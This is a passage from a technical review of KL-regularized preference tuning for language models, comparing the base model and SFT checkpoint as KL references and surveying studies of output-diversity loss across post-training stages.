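Suppose b and s are the same as before, and the reward is 1 for one of the neglected plots and 0 for everything else. The expected reward is then the probability of that plot. At an expected reward of 0.5, both policies give the rewarded plot a probability of 0.50. The checkpoint-tilted policy gives the old favorite 0.34 and each of the other six plots 0.026, while the base-tilted policy gives each of the other seven 0.071. All divergences are in nats.

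| Expected reward | Model that is tilted | KL to the checkpoint | KL to the base | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Checkpoint | 0.14 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Base | 0.65 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | Checkpoint | 0.83 | 0.79 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Base | 1.15 | 0.41 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | Checkpoint | 1.91 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | Base | 2.03 | 1.19 | 2.4 |

At an expected reward of 0.5, the first policy has the lower KL to the checkpoint (0.83 versus 1.15), but the second has the lower KL to the base (0.41 versus 0.79). Which policy is better on a reward–KL plot therefore depends on the reference model. Because the base model here is uniform, the second policy's lower KL to the base also means that it has higher entropy.

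The disagreement shrinks as the reward rises because both families end at the same policy, which always gives the rewarded plot. If several plots are equally good, some disagreement remains even at full reward. In the earlier case with two good plots, the 93–7 split and the even split both earn the full reward. The 93–7 split has a lower KL to the checkpoint than the even split (0.36 versus 1.02) but a higher KL to the base (1.82 versus 1.39).

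For some rewards, such as one that is 1 for the checkpoint's most likely plot and 0 for the rest, tilting b and tilting s produce exactly the same policies. This happens whenever log(s/b) rises in proportion to the reward, which means that SFT had already moved the base model along its frontier. The choice of reference matters when SFT changed probabilities for reasons unrelated to the reward.

In general, changing the reference from the checkpoint to the base model reverses the KL ranking of two policies with equal reward when the policy with the lower KL to the checkpoint has the larger SFT term, and the gap between their SFT terms is larger than the gap between their KLs to the checkpoint. The example proves that this is possible, but it can't show how often it happens with real models.

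### What changes on the plot

The usual plot measures divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the checkpoint is at zero. Measured from the base model, the checkpoint's divergence is 0.75 nats in the frog example. Its reward in that example is only 0.05, while the base model gets 0.125 at zero divergence. With a real base model that seldom answers the prompt, SFT would normally raise reward substantially as it increased divergence, and a plot measured from the base model would show both changes.

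KL to the base model can also fall as reward increases during training. As the checkpoint-tilted policy's expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.23, its KL to the base falls from 0.75 to 0.62 nats, because preference tuning is undoing part of what SFT did. KL to the base then rises, while KL to the checkpoint increases throughout.

Policies that overlap when KL is measured from one reference model can separate when it is measured from the other, as policies A and B did in the earlier example. If a reward model were indifferent among plots, B's return toward the base model would look wasteful on the usual graph, because it would increase KL from the fine-tuned checkpoint without increasing reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that some changes to a policy have this effect. Restoring neglected but equally good answers is one such change, and it appears as an improvement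 only when KL is measured from the base model.

Measuring KL from the base model also gives a natural place on the plot to methods that skip SFT, which have no SFT checkpoint to measure from. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens to train on during SFT, compares reinforcement learning runs with different starting points. The run started from the base model reached a KL of about 0.17, while runs started from two SFT checkpoints stayed below 0.05. *ProFit* interprets the low values as evidence that its method keeps updates in a safe region and preserves general linguistic coherence. If each run measured KL from its own starting model, as is usual, the curves have different origins, and the SFT runs' values leave out the divergence caused by SFT itself. However, the run started from the base model had a separate problem, because its entropy collapsed and then rebounded to very high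 values.

A real base model also adds a large common offset to the divergence. With the base model that tells a story in one of 100 attempts, every policy that always tells stories moves 4.6 nats to the right. The two policies with an expected reward of 0.5 are then at 5.40 and 5.02 nats. Their order and the 0.38-nat gap don't change, but the gap is now easy to overlook.

### Which reference published frontiers use

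The well-known early frontiers start at a fine-tuned model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted curves for the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of KL from the initial SFT policy. The curves are d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants. Both set the reward to zero at d = 0, so the SFT checkpoint is the origin by definition. The same formulas wouldn't apply to KL from the base model, because the checkpoint would then have a positive d.

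*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, plotted average reward against KL from the reference policy for 22 training runs on a sentiment task. It concluded that DPO strictly dominated PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This ranking applies to KL measured from the reference policy chosen for the comparison.

Recent papers still plot reward against KL to the SFT policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does this for its method and PPO on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset, and finds nearly the same curve for the two methods. Methods with matching curves could still differ in their KL to the base model, as policies A and B do.

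Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their reference the "base" model, but define it as a model after pretraining and SFT. Their summarization experiment used a Pythia-1B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and their safety experiment used Zephyr-7B, a chat model. They computed the theoretical frontier for each and found that best-of-n came close to it at every divergence budget, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell substantially short. This is good evidence that the training algorithms diverge more from their starting model than they need to. Best-of-n closely follows the checkpoint-tilted family, so its near-optimality doesn't transfer to divergence measured from the pretrained model.

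Their vertical axis would change too, because it shows the gain over the reference's average reward. The frog policies with an expected reward of 0.5 have gained 0.45 over the checkpoint but only 0.375 over the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the best policy's gain is exactly β[KL(π* || ref) + KL(ref || π*)]. For the checkpoint-tilted policy, that is 0.34 × (0.83 + 0.49) = 0.45. When rewards are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the square-root limit described earlier, σ√(2K).

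No published study appears to plot the same policies against both references, so it is unknown how often the choice of reference would change the ranking of real methods. Part of the comparison could be done without training, by applying the estimator from Monteiro Paes and colleagues to a pretrained model and to its SFT checkpoint. It estimates a frontier using only samples from the reference model and their rewards, and in their tests about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough. However, the estimator converges slowly at small β, and a base model that rarely answers the prompt would probably need many more samples.

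### Penalizing both divergences

A developer doesn't have to choose one reference for the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an exact solution for a weighted sum of KL penalties. With weight α on the base model and 1 − α on the checkpoint,

α KL(π || b) + (1 − α) KL(π || s) = KL(π || m) − log C,

where m(y) = b(y)^α · s(y)^(1−α) / C, and C makes the probabilities sum to one. Two penalties thus act like one penalty toward a geometric mixture, and the paper shows that the best policy is that mixture tilted by reward. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, had earlier solved only a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mixture instead.

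In the frog example, equal weights reduce the checkpoint's 13 to 1 preference to 3.6 to 1. At an expected reward of 0.5, the resulting policy has a KL of 0.93 to the checkpoint and 0.50 to the base, and its effective number of plots is 4.9. Each KL is within about 0.1 nats of the lowest possible at that reward. A geometric mixture still gives little probability to anything that either model makes very rare. This helps suppress the base model's non-answers, but it also limits the recovery of answers that SFT nearly eliminated.

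Experiments with several reference models have mostly had other aims. Le and colleagues combined different chat models and reported that this improved accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, by up to 7% when preference data was scarce. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested seven instruction-tuned or chat references and found that ordinary DPO with any of six of them as the single reference beat nearly every multi-reference method. They suggest treating the reference only as a check on grammatical coherence. Both studies measured accuracy at classifying preference pairs, which would not detect a loss of diversity, and neither used a pretrained base model as a reference.

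He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use a mix of the SFT model and the current policy as the reference, so the reference moves as preference tuning proceeds. On a helpfulness task, adding a second penalty to PPO, for divergence from the current policy, raised the mean reward from 9.07 to 9.52 and improved the reward–KL frontier. However, the moving reference doesn't create a new family of optimal policies. If training converges, the current policy equals the optimum, and solving their formula for the optimum gives the SFT model tilted by exp[r/(αβ)], where α is the weight on the SFT model. This is the original family with a weaker penalty, so the better frontier must come from more successful optimization. The probability ratio between two equally rewarded responses would still be the same as under the SFT model.

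### The case for measuring from the checkpoint

KL divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint isolates the change made by preference tuning. If two algorithms start from the same checkpoint and optimize the same reward, SFT doesn't account for any difference between them, and a plot of reward against this divergence shows how far each moved the model to reach a given reward. Measuring from the base model would add the same large offset to both, and each algorithm's result would also depend on how its changes happened to line up with SFT's.

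The reward model is also most reliable near the checkpoint's output, one of the practical reasons for the convention. In the frog example, this isn't a problem for the base-tilted policy, because it gives the unrewarded neglected plots only 1.4 times the checkpoint's probability. But if SFT had cut those plots to 0.1% each, a policy that restored them to about 7% each would produce them 71 times as often as the checkpoint did, and the reward model might have seen almost none of them. Measuring the frontier from the base model would make such a policy look better where its reward score is least certain, so human ratings or a separate reward model would have to confirm the score.

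These arguments support measuring divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint when every method on the plot shares that checkpoint. They don't apply to comparisons between pipelines with different SFT stages, because zero divergence then corresponds to a different model on each curve.

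## Training experiments that vary the penalty or the reference model

The derivations so far assume that training finds the best policy for its penalty and reference model. In practice it often doesn't, so this section looks at experiments that changed one part of the setup. Many measured only response quality. Those that measured diversity mostly compared the tuned policy with a fine-tuned checkpoint or another tuned policy, and only one compared it with a pretrained model.

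### A stronger penalty with less diversity

If a KL penalty toward the checkpoint preserves diversity, a larger coefficient β should preserve more of it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on human-written summaries, then ran PPO with a KL penalty toward that checkpoint, using β = 0.05 in their main runs. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored how much the 16 differed.

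The tuned policy's n-gram and sentence-embedding diversity were much lower than the checkpoint's. A third score, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues then repeated the training with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher penalties led to less diverse summaries, which GPT-4 also generally judged to be worse. The appendix charts these results without printing the values.

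This differs from what the formula for the best policy predicts. As β grows, that policy approaches the checkpoint, which was more diverse than the tuned policy. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy's KL to the checkpoint is σ²/(2β²), so raising β from 0.05 to 1.0 should cut this KL by a factor of 400. Diversity could fall at intermediate values of β, but at β = 1.0 it should be fairly close to the checkpoint's unless rewards vary a lot.

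The cause is therefore probably in the training process. The penalty equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy term alone would push all probability onto the checkpoint's single most likely response, and the entropy term prevents this. One possible cause is that PPO reduces cross-entropy more reliably than it maintains entropy, in which case a larger β would make the policy narrower. In the frog example, the checkpoint gives one plot a probability of 0.65 and each of the other seven 0.05. If the entropy term had only half its proper effect, a very large β would make the favorite 169 times as likely as each other plot, up from 13 times, and reduce the effective number of plots from 3.8 to 1.3.

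Noise is another possible explanation. These PPO runs normalized advantages, rescaling the learning signal to a fixed spread. At a large β, most of that signal would come from sampled differences in log-probability, and the policy may have drifted without getting much closer to the checkpoint. Both explanations are conjectures, and the appendix doesn't report the KL that each run reached, which would help to decide between them. In GX-Chen and colleagues' task with two correct answers, training also lost more diversity than the formula predicts.

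The sweep shows that adjusting β was not a usable way to control diversity in these runs. It doesn't show how much of LLaMA's original diversity survived, because the comparison was with the SFT checkpoint. The result may not extend to longer answers. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity in initial tests on instruction-following models. They attribute this to the diversity scores, which were designed for short texts.

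### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

The method that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β as the weight on the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, α. The best policy is then proportional to

ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α),

which is the usual best policy raised to the power β/α and renormalized. With α = 2β, the checkpoint's 13 to 1 preference between two equally rewarded plots shrinks to 3.6 to 1.

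That is the same ratio as under equal penalties toward the checkpoint and the base model. Soft Preference Learning in effect keeps the ordinary KL penalty and adds a bonus of (α − β) times the entropy. Since entropy is a constant minus the KL from a uniform distribution, the bonus acts as a second KL penalty, toward a model that gives every text the same probability. The ratios match because the base model in the frog example is uniform over plots. A real base model gives sensible text a higher probability than gibberish, but the bonus pulls toward making them equally likely, so quality would probably suffer when α is large.

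Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, with β fixed at 0.1 and α between 1 and 11 times β. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared the results with ordinary DPO at various sampling temperatures. Their method gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It still gave the better trade-off in six when they added three sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens to the DPO comparison. At high temperatures, DPO's responses became mostly nonsensical, while their method's responses never did.

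The extra diversity helped only on hard grade-school math problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems.

So a separate weight on entropy controlled diversity, unlike β in the summarization runs. This doesn't confirm that PPO fails to maintain entropy, because Slocum and colleagues trained with a DPO-style loss on fixed pairs of responses. It also doesn't show how much of the pretrained model's diversity was retained, because they compared their method with DPO, started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and used an SFT checkpoint as the "base model" in their separate calibration test.

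### A broad and a narrow reference

Cha and Cho varied the reference model instead of the penalty. Developers often distill a large model into a small one, then apply preference tuning to the small model and also use it as the reference. Like SFT, distillation trains a model on a selected or sharpened set of outputs, which can make rare kinds of output disappear.

The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution was an equal mixture of eight round clusters, or modes, on a three-by-three grid with an empty center. A broad model with six clusters was trained on samples from the true distribution, and a narrow model with three or four clusters was trained on sharpened samples from the broad model. Points near the center of one true cluster, the target, received a reward of up to 10.

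Cha and Cho compared two pipelines that end with a model of the same small size. In the narrow-first pipeline, they distilled the broad model into a narrow one, then tuned the narrow model with its untuned version as the reference. In the broad-first pipeline, they tuned the broad model with its untuned version as the reference, then distilled it. They ran both pipelines with PPO, GRPO and DPO, using 20 random seeds per setting.

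Their measures match the two directions of KL. *Overall recall* is the average log-probability that a model gives to samples from the truth. It equals a constant minus the forward KL from the truth to the model, so a difference in recall is exactly a difference in forward KL. *Overall precision* is the average log-probability that the truth gives to the model's own samples, which is the cross-entropy part of the reverse KL with its sign flipped. *Target precision* is the same average with only the target cluster as the truth. In one example, before any preference tuning, the values were:

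| | Broad model, six clusters | Narrow model, four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall precision | −2.272 | −2.270 |
| Overall recall | −2.005 | −2.960 |
| Target precision | −34.8 | −51.5 |

Distillation raised the forward KL by 0.96 nats but barely changed overall precision, which depends only on the model's own samples. The caption for this example gives an exponent of 10 for sharpening the teacher's samples, but the appendix gives 1.25, so it is unclear how strongly they were sharpened.

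After tuning, the broad-first pipeline had higher reward and target precision in nearly all settings. Its results also varied less between seeds, except when DPO used a fixed set of pairs. The narrow-first pipeline did not catch up with more training iterations, and a limit of three clusters made it more erratic. At β of 1.0 or more, it sometimes had higher overall recall, but its target precision had collapsed. It had spread probability over the plane without finding the target, which Cha and Cho call misleading recall.

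They give two reasons for the narrow-first pipeline's failure. In the *sampling trap*, a narrow model almost never produces the target, so training has nothing to reward. Consistent with this, the broad model produced more than twice as many near-maximum-reward samples as the three-cluster model. In the *learning trap*, the KL penalty keeps the model from moving to a region where the reference now assigns little probability.

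The setup allows a rough check of the learning trap. Each true cluster has a variance of 0.05, and neighboring clusters appear to be 1.5 apart. If the narrow model still covers a cluster next to the target, at its true width, but no longer covers the target, a policy concentrated on the target has a KL of about 1.5²/(2 × 0.05) = 22.5 nats from the reference. At β = 0.5 the penalty is about 11, more than the largest possible reward. At β = 0.1 it is about 2, which the reward easily outweighs. The learning trap can therefore explain failures at large β, but at small β a failure would have to come from sampling or the optimizer.

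This comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting model, because each pipeline starts from the model it also uses as its reference. The broad model also has more clusters available to it. Isolating the penalty's effect would require starting both runs from the same policy and changing only the frozen reference.

### The same comparison with language models

The second experiment used the SmolLM2 family of small language models. Cha and Cho treated the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model as the truth and sampled ten million texts from it, all beginning with the word "The". They trained a 360-million-parameter model on those texts as the broad reference, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter narrow reference at a sampling temperature of 0.95. The reward came from another 135-million-parameter model, distilled from the broad reference at a temperature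 of 0.8, and was higher for text to which that model assigned higher probability.

With PPO, the broad-first pipeline ended with higher reward, target precision and overall recall than the narrow-first pipeline, averaged over three seeds. With DPO, it again had higher reward and target precision, but slightly lower overall recall. These results also appear only in charts.

Overall recall here measures coverage of a pretrained model's output. It equals the negative forward KL from the 1.7-billion-parameter base, plus a constant. This experiment therefore comes closest of the group to testing retained diversity, although the pretrained model is larger than either model being tuned and the texts are not answers to prompts.

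Three features of the experiment weaken the evidence about breadth. The broad reference is 2.7 times larger than the narrow one, so its advantage may come from capacity. The reward also favored text the broad model already produced most often, because a low temperature concentrates a model on its likeliest text. The narrow model had moved slightly in the same direction, so the target was not something rare that it had lost. Finally, Cha and Cho chose PPO checkpoints from before the policy began repeating a few high-reward sentences. This made the comparison fairer but excluded the stage of training at which the most diversity disappears.

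### How much SFT comes before reinforcement learning

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SFT. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, whose pretraining data contained none of the test problems, on 100,000 worked math solutions and saved checkpoints during training. The moderately trained checkpoint had seen the data twice and the over-trained one 32 times. Thirty-two passes is a lot, though InstructGPT's developers used 16. The last column gives the average score after reinforcement learning, over a group of math benchmarks and a group of other benchmarks.

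| SFT checkpoint | Entropy per token | Pass@1 on MATH-500 | Pass@k on MATH-500 | Average score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% | – |
| Moderately trained | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 17.0 |
| Over-trained | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% | 14.9 |

The over-trained checkpoint was slightly better than the moderately trained one on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given several attempts. If the entropies are in nats, it effectively had 1.02 tokens to choose from at each step, compared with 1.20 for the moderately trained one. More entropy is not always useful, since the under-trained checkpoint had the highest entropy and the lowest pass@k.

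The over-trained checkpoint's average was 0.9 points higher before reinforcement learning, but the training raised it by only 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the moderately trained checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the best scores after SFT would therefore have given the worse final model.

Cha and Cho's learning trap can't account for much of this gap, because each math run used its own SFT checkpoint as the reference with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent with no KL penalty. The agent's success rate on retail tasks was 78.3% from the moderately trained start and 70.3% from the over-trained start. On airline tasks the over-trained start did better, with 19.9% compared with 16.1%. Where over-training did harm in these runs, the cause was the starting policy rather than the penalty for moving away from the reference.

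The over-trained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less. Reinforcement learning also changed the weights far less than SFT had. Weight distance and KL divergence are different measures, but if they rose together here, the over-trained run would have the smaller KL divergence from its own checkpoint while ending much further from the base model.

Another test supports the view that drift from the base model was part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues averaged the over-trained weights equally with the base model's before reinforcement learning, the final average rose from 14.9 to 17.0. They measured diversity only before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the policies that started out more diverse stayed more diverse.

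### When DPO's gradient fades

Cha and Cho argue that the learning trap affects DPO too. DPO's loss depends on z = β(Δ_π − Δ_ref), where Δ is a model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient from each pair is proportional to σ(−z). If the reference gives the chosen response a tiny probability, Δ_ref is very negative, so z is large even when Δ_π is near zero. The gradient then vanishes, and the model learns almost nothing from that pair.

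The algebra is correct, but it doesn't describe the start of training. DPO normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so Δ_π = Δ_ref and z = 0. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of σ(0) = 0.5, however rare its chosen response is. Δ_π gets near zero only after training has made the chosen response about as likely as the rejected one.

How soon the gradient fades depends on β. Its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 once the policy's probability ratio of chosen to rejected response has grown by a factor of 3^(1/β), which is about 5 at β = 0.7, the value in the SmolLM2 runs, and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, then by the time the policy gives them equal probability, the weight is 0.008 at β = 0.7 but 0.33 at β = 0.1. Long responses can differ in probability by much more than a factor of 1,000 because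 the differences add up over tokens, so fading can matter at small β as well.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) correctly show in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that the gradient shrinks once the policy's margin Δ_π exceeds the reference's margin Δ_ref, even if the policy still prefers the wrong response. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_π = −1, the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but the gradient weight has already dropped to 0.12.

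This fading follows from the KL-penalized objective, whose best policy may still favor the rejected response if the reference favored it strongly. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, changes the objective by replacing Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). When the reference favors the rejected response, HyPO treats it as if it gave both responses equal probability.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with HyPO from the same SFT checkpoint, which was also the reference. The model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of test pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. A GPT-4 judge also preferred HyPO's answers, 55.9% to 44.1%. Ignoring the reference's preferences might bring back good responses that SFT had made rare, or it might concentrate the policy further on whatever raters like. They did not report a measure of diversity, so their results don't show which happened.

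### Other references for DPO

DPO can use a reference other than the model that training starts from. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tuned two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters each with several references. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The table shows the best score across the β values they tried.

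| Reference | Starting from a Mistral 7B SFT model | Starting from Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The starting checkpoint | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |
| The starting checkpoint, without the prompt | 13.63 | – |
| None | 12.84 | – |

A stronger reference helped only when it was related to the model being tuned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need similar architectures or pretraining data. The best result, 20.25, was just below the reference's own score of 20.55, so the tuned model may mainly have become more like its reference. The best β was also much larger with a suitable outside reference (1.0 instead of 0.01 or 0.02).

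An outside reference differs from the policy at the first step, so z no longer starts at zero, and the situation that Cha and Cho describe can occur immediately. If the outside model strongly prefers a rejected response and the starting checkpoint doesn't, the pair starts with a weak gradient.

Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference, the last row of the table, maximizes reward plus β times the policy's entropy. For texts up to a fixed length, this is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, so removing the reference amounts to choosing the broadest possible reference. The resulting model wrote answers twice as long as those from ordinary DPO and scored lower.

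SimPO and ORPO use no reference model. In its place, SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, and ORPO adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 27.3% to 22.6% for Mistral 7B and by 30.7% to 24.3% for Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's apparent advantage over DPO for Mistral 7B depended on DPO's β. DPO scored 16.25 at β = 0.01, compared with 14.7 for ORPO.

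That sensitivity to β makes all such rankings less certain. For the Mistral model, DPO's score rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. The Tülu model's output degenerated at 0.005. At small β, training drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and answers got longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. They measured scores, response lengths and how well the models ranked pairs, but not diversity.

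None of these DPO experiments used a pretrained model as the reference, but Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on a large preference dataset for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the raw base model, its SFT checkpoint and a version further tuned with SimPO. Stronger models less often gave the rejected response the higher probability, though even the SimPO model did so in about 45% of pairs. A raw base model would therefore probably favor the rejected response more often than the SFT checkpoint does, and DPO would have to move further from it to fit the same data. Part of this difference may just reflect length, because Yuan and colleagues did not normalize for it and longer responses usually have a lower total probability.

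## Diversity measured at each stage of released models

The training experiments provide little evidence about how much diversity a pipeline loses before preference tuning begins. Released models can provide more, because some developers publish the base model, the SFT checkpoint and every later version of the same model, and anyone can give them all the same prompts and compare the samples. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that studies of creative writing typically compare a base model with one finished model. That comparison can't separate the diversity lost in SFT from the diversity lost in later stages. The paper instead follows a single lineage through four stages.

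### Two lineages from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think lineage, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct lineage, which answers directly. Both lineages went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. (The other six versions skipped SFT and DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.)

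The 15 tasks included summarization, math, code, story writing and questions on contested topics, mostly with 500 prompts each. Each model generated 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers, mainly by the average distance between their sentence embeddings. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

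| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of the base model's diversity kept | Share of the SFT checkpoint's diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 100% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 55% |

The last column is derived from the others. Think kept all the diversity of its fine-tuned checkpoint, while Instruct lost nearly half of the diversity of its own. Both lost about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

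On story prompts, the base model's 16 responses had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to about seven different stories. The score was 2.9 after SFT in the Think lineage and 3.2 in the Instruct lineage, and both final models scored 2.6. So most of the loss of diversity on these prompts happened before preference tuning started.

Diversity fell in meaning more than in wording. On the same story prompts, n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by n-gram diversity alone, the stories would seem to have become more diverse after post-training.

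The low temperature doesn't explain these losses. The base model scored 0.37 at its recommended sampling settings and 0.32 at the settings used for every model, so using the same settings made the losses look slightly smaller.

### The data behind the two SFT stages

Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Think lost more diversity at SFT, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the two teachers' uniform answers. They advise developers who value diversity to use data from more models.

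Instruct's SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, which complicates this comparison. Average diversity along the Instruct lineage therefore fell from 100% to 38% after Think-SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The "38 points lost at SFT" are the net result of a 62-point loss and a 24-point gain.

The gain is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to reduce a model's diversity, but it doesn't show what the same data would do to a fresh base model, which has far more diversity to lose. The gain also didn't appear on every task. In Karouzos and colleagues' scores, Instruct-SFT was less diverse than Think-SFT on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, although they describe Think-SFT's larger loss as uniform across all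 15 tasks.

Regained diversity may also differ from what the base model had. If the model learned several new ways to answer from the new examples, its diversity score would rise even if none of the base model's lost answers came back. An embedding distance can't distinguish new answers from recovered ones, but a forward KL from the base model would stay high if the old answers were still missing.

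Instruct's training passed through Think-SFT before Instruct-SFT, which also makes "the SFT checkpoint" ambiguous for Instruct. Diversity fell 28 points from Instruct-SFT to the final model but only 4 points from Think-SFT, because the second round of SFT had restored most of the diversity that DPO and reinforcement learning then removed.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's narrow answers could also come from the reasoning itself, since a model that always reasons its way to the same conclusion will give the same answer. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the weights, not the format.

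Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 for CNN/DailyMail and from 0.09 to 0.17 for XSum. The summaries also got much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of the model's summaries that a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the added diversity may therefore have been among bad summaries.

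### A score based on surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity at each stage of the older OLMo-2 7B with a different kind of score. They gave ten responses to the same prompt, one after another, to a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B. The tenth response is easier to predict from the first nine when the responses resemble each other than when they are diverse.

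The surprise of the last response, a, is the number of bits per byte that the reading model needs to predict it, averaged over 25 random orderings of the ten. On its own, a would be highest for random characters, which nothing can predict. The score therefore multiplies it by a coherence term:

D = a · 2^(−h),

where h is the average number of bits per byte when the model reads each response separately. In a test with made-up responses, ten paraphrases of one text scored 0.09, ten coherent responses of several different kinds scored 0.19, and random characters scored 0.05.

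For OLMo-2, Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, and NoveltyBench, which contains prompts that should have many different good answers. They used a temperature of 1.0.

| Stage | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

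The score fell at every stage on both sets. SFT caused the largest drop, and the last stage caused only a small one. OLMo-2's recipe includes a KL penalty in the last stage, but the small drop is weak evidence that the penalty protected diversity, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and also changed average diversity by only 4 or 5 points.

Khoriaty and colleagues write that all three of their planned comparisons were significant on both prompt sets, but their table gives p = 1.0 for SFT against DPO on AlpacaEval. That value is probably a mistake, because the same row gives an effect size of 0.675 over 150 prompts, which should produce a very small p-value. The difference between DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts has a much smaller effect size, 0.227, and its p-value is 0.004. The drop in diversity at DPO is therefore probably real.

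Using the score to compare a base model with its successors raises more serious doubts. In the test with made-up responses, the highest score (0.41) went to a mixture of coherent and incoherent text, not to coherent responses of different kinds. Samples from a base model may well be such a mixture. The base model also received the bare prompt, while the later models received it in their chat format, so some of the base model's measured diversity probably comes from text that doesn't answer the prompt. Both problems would exaggerate the drop at SFT.

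A third problem works in the opposite direction. If reading the other responses doesn't make the last one harder to predict, then a is at most h, and D is at most h · 2^(−h), which has a maximum of 0.531 at h = 1.44 bits per byte. The base model's 0.481 is 91% of that maximum, so a more diverse base model could score only slightly higher.

Bits per byte tend to fall as a response gets longer, so Khoriaty and colleagues cut all responses to a prompt to the length of the shortest one. They dropped prompts where this left fewer than 50 bytes, removing 50 of the 200 AlpacaEval prompts and 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The scores mostly describe how responses begin, where tuned models tend to be most uniform. The decline in diversity also appeared on the full set of prompts with uncut responses, so truncation didn't cause it but may have changed its size.

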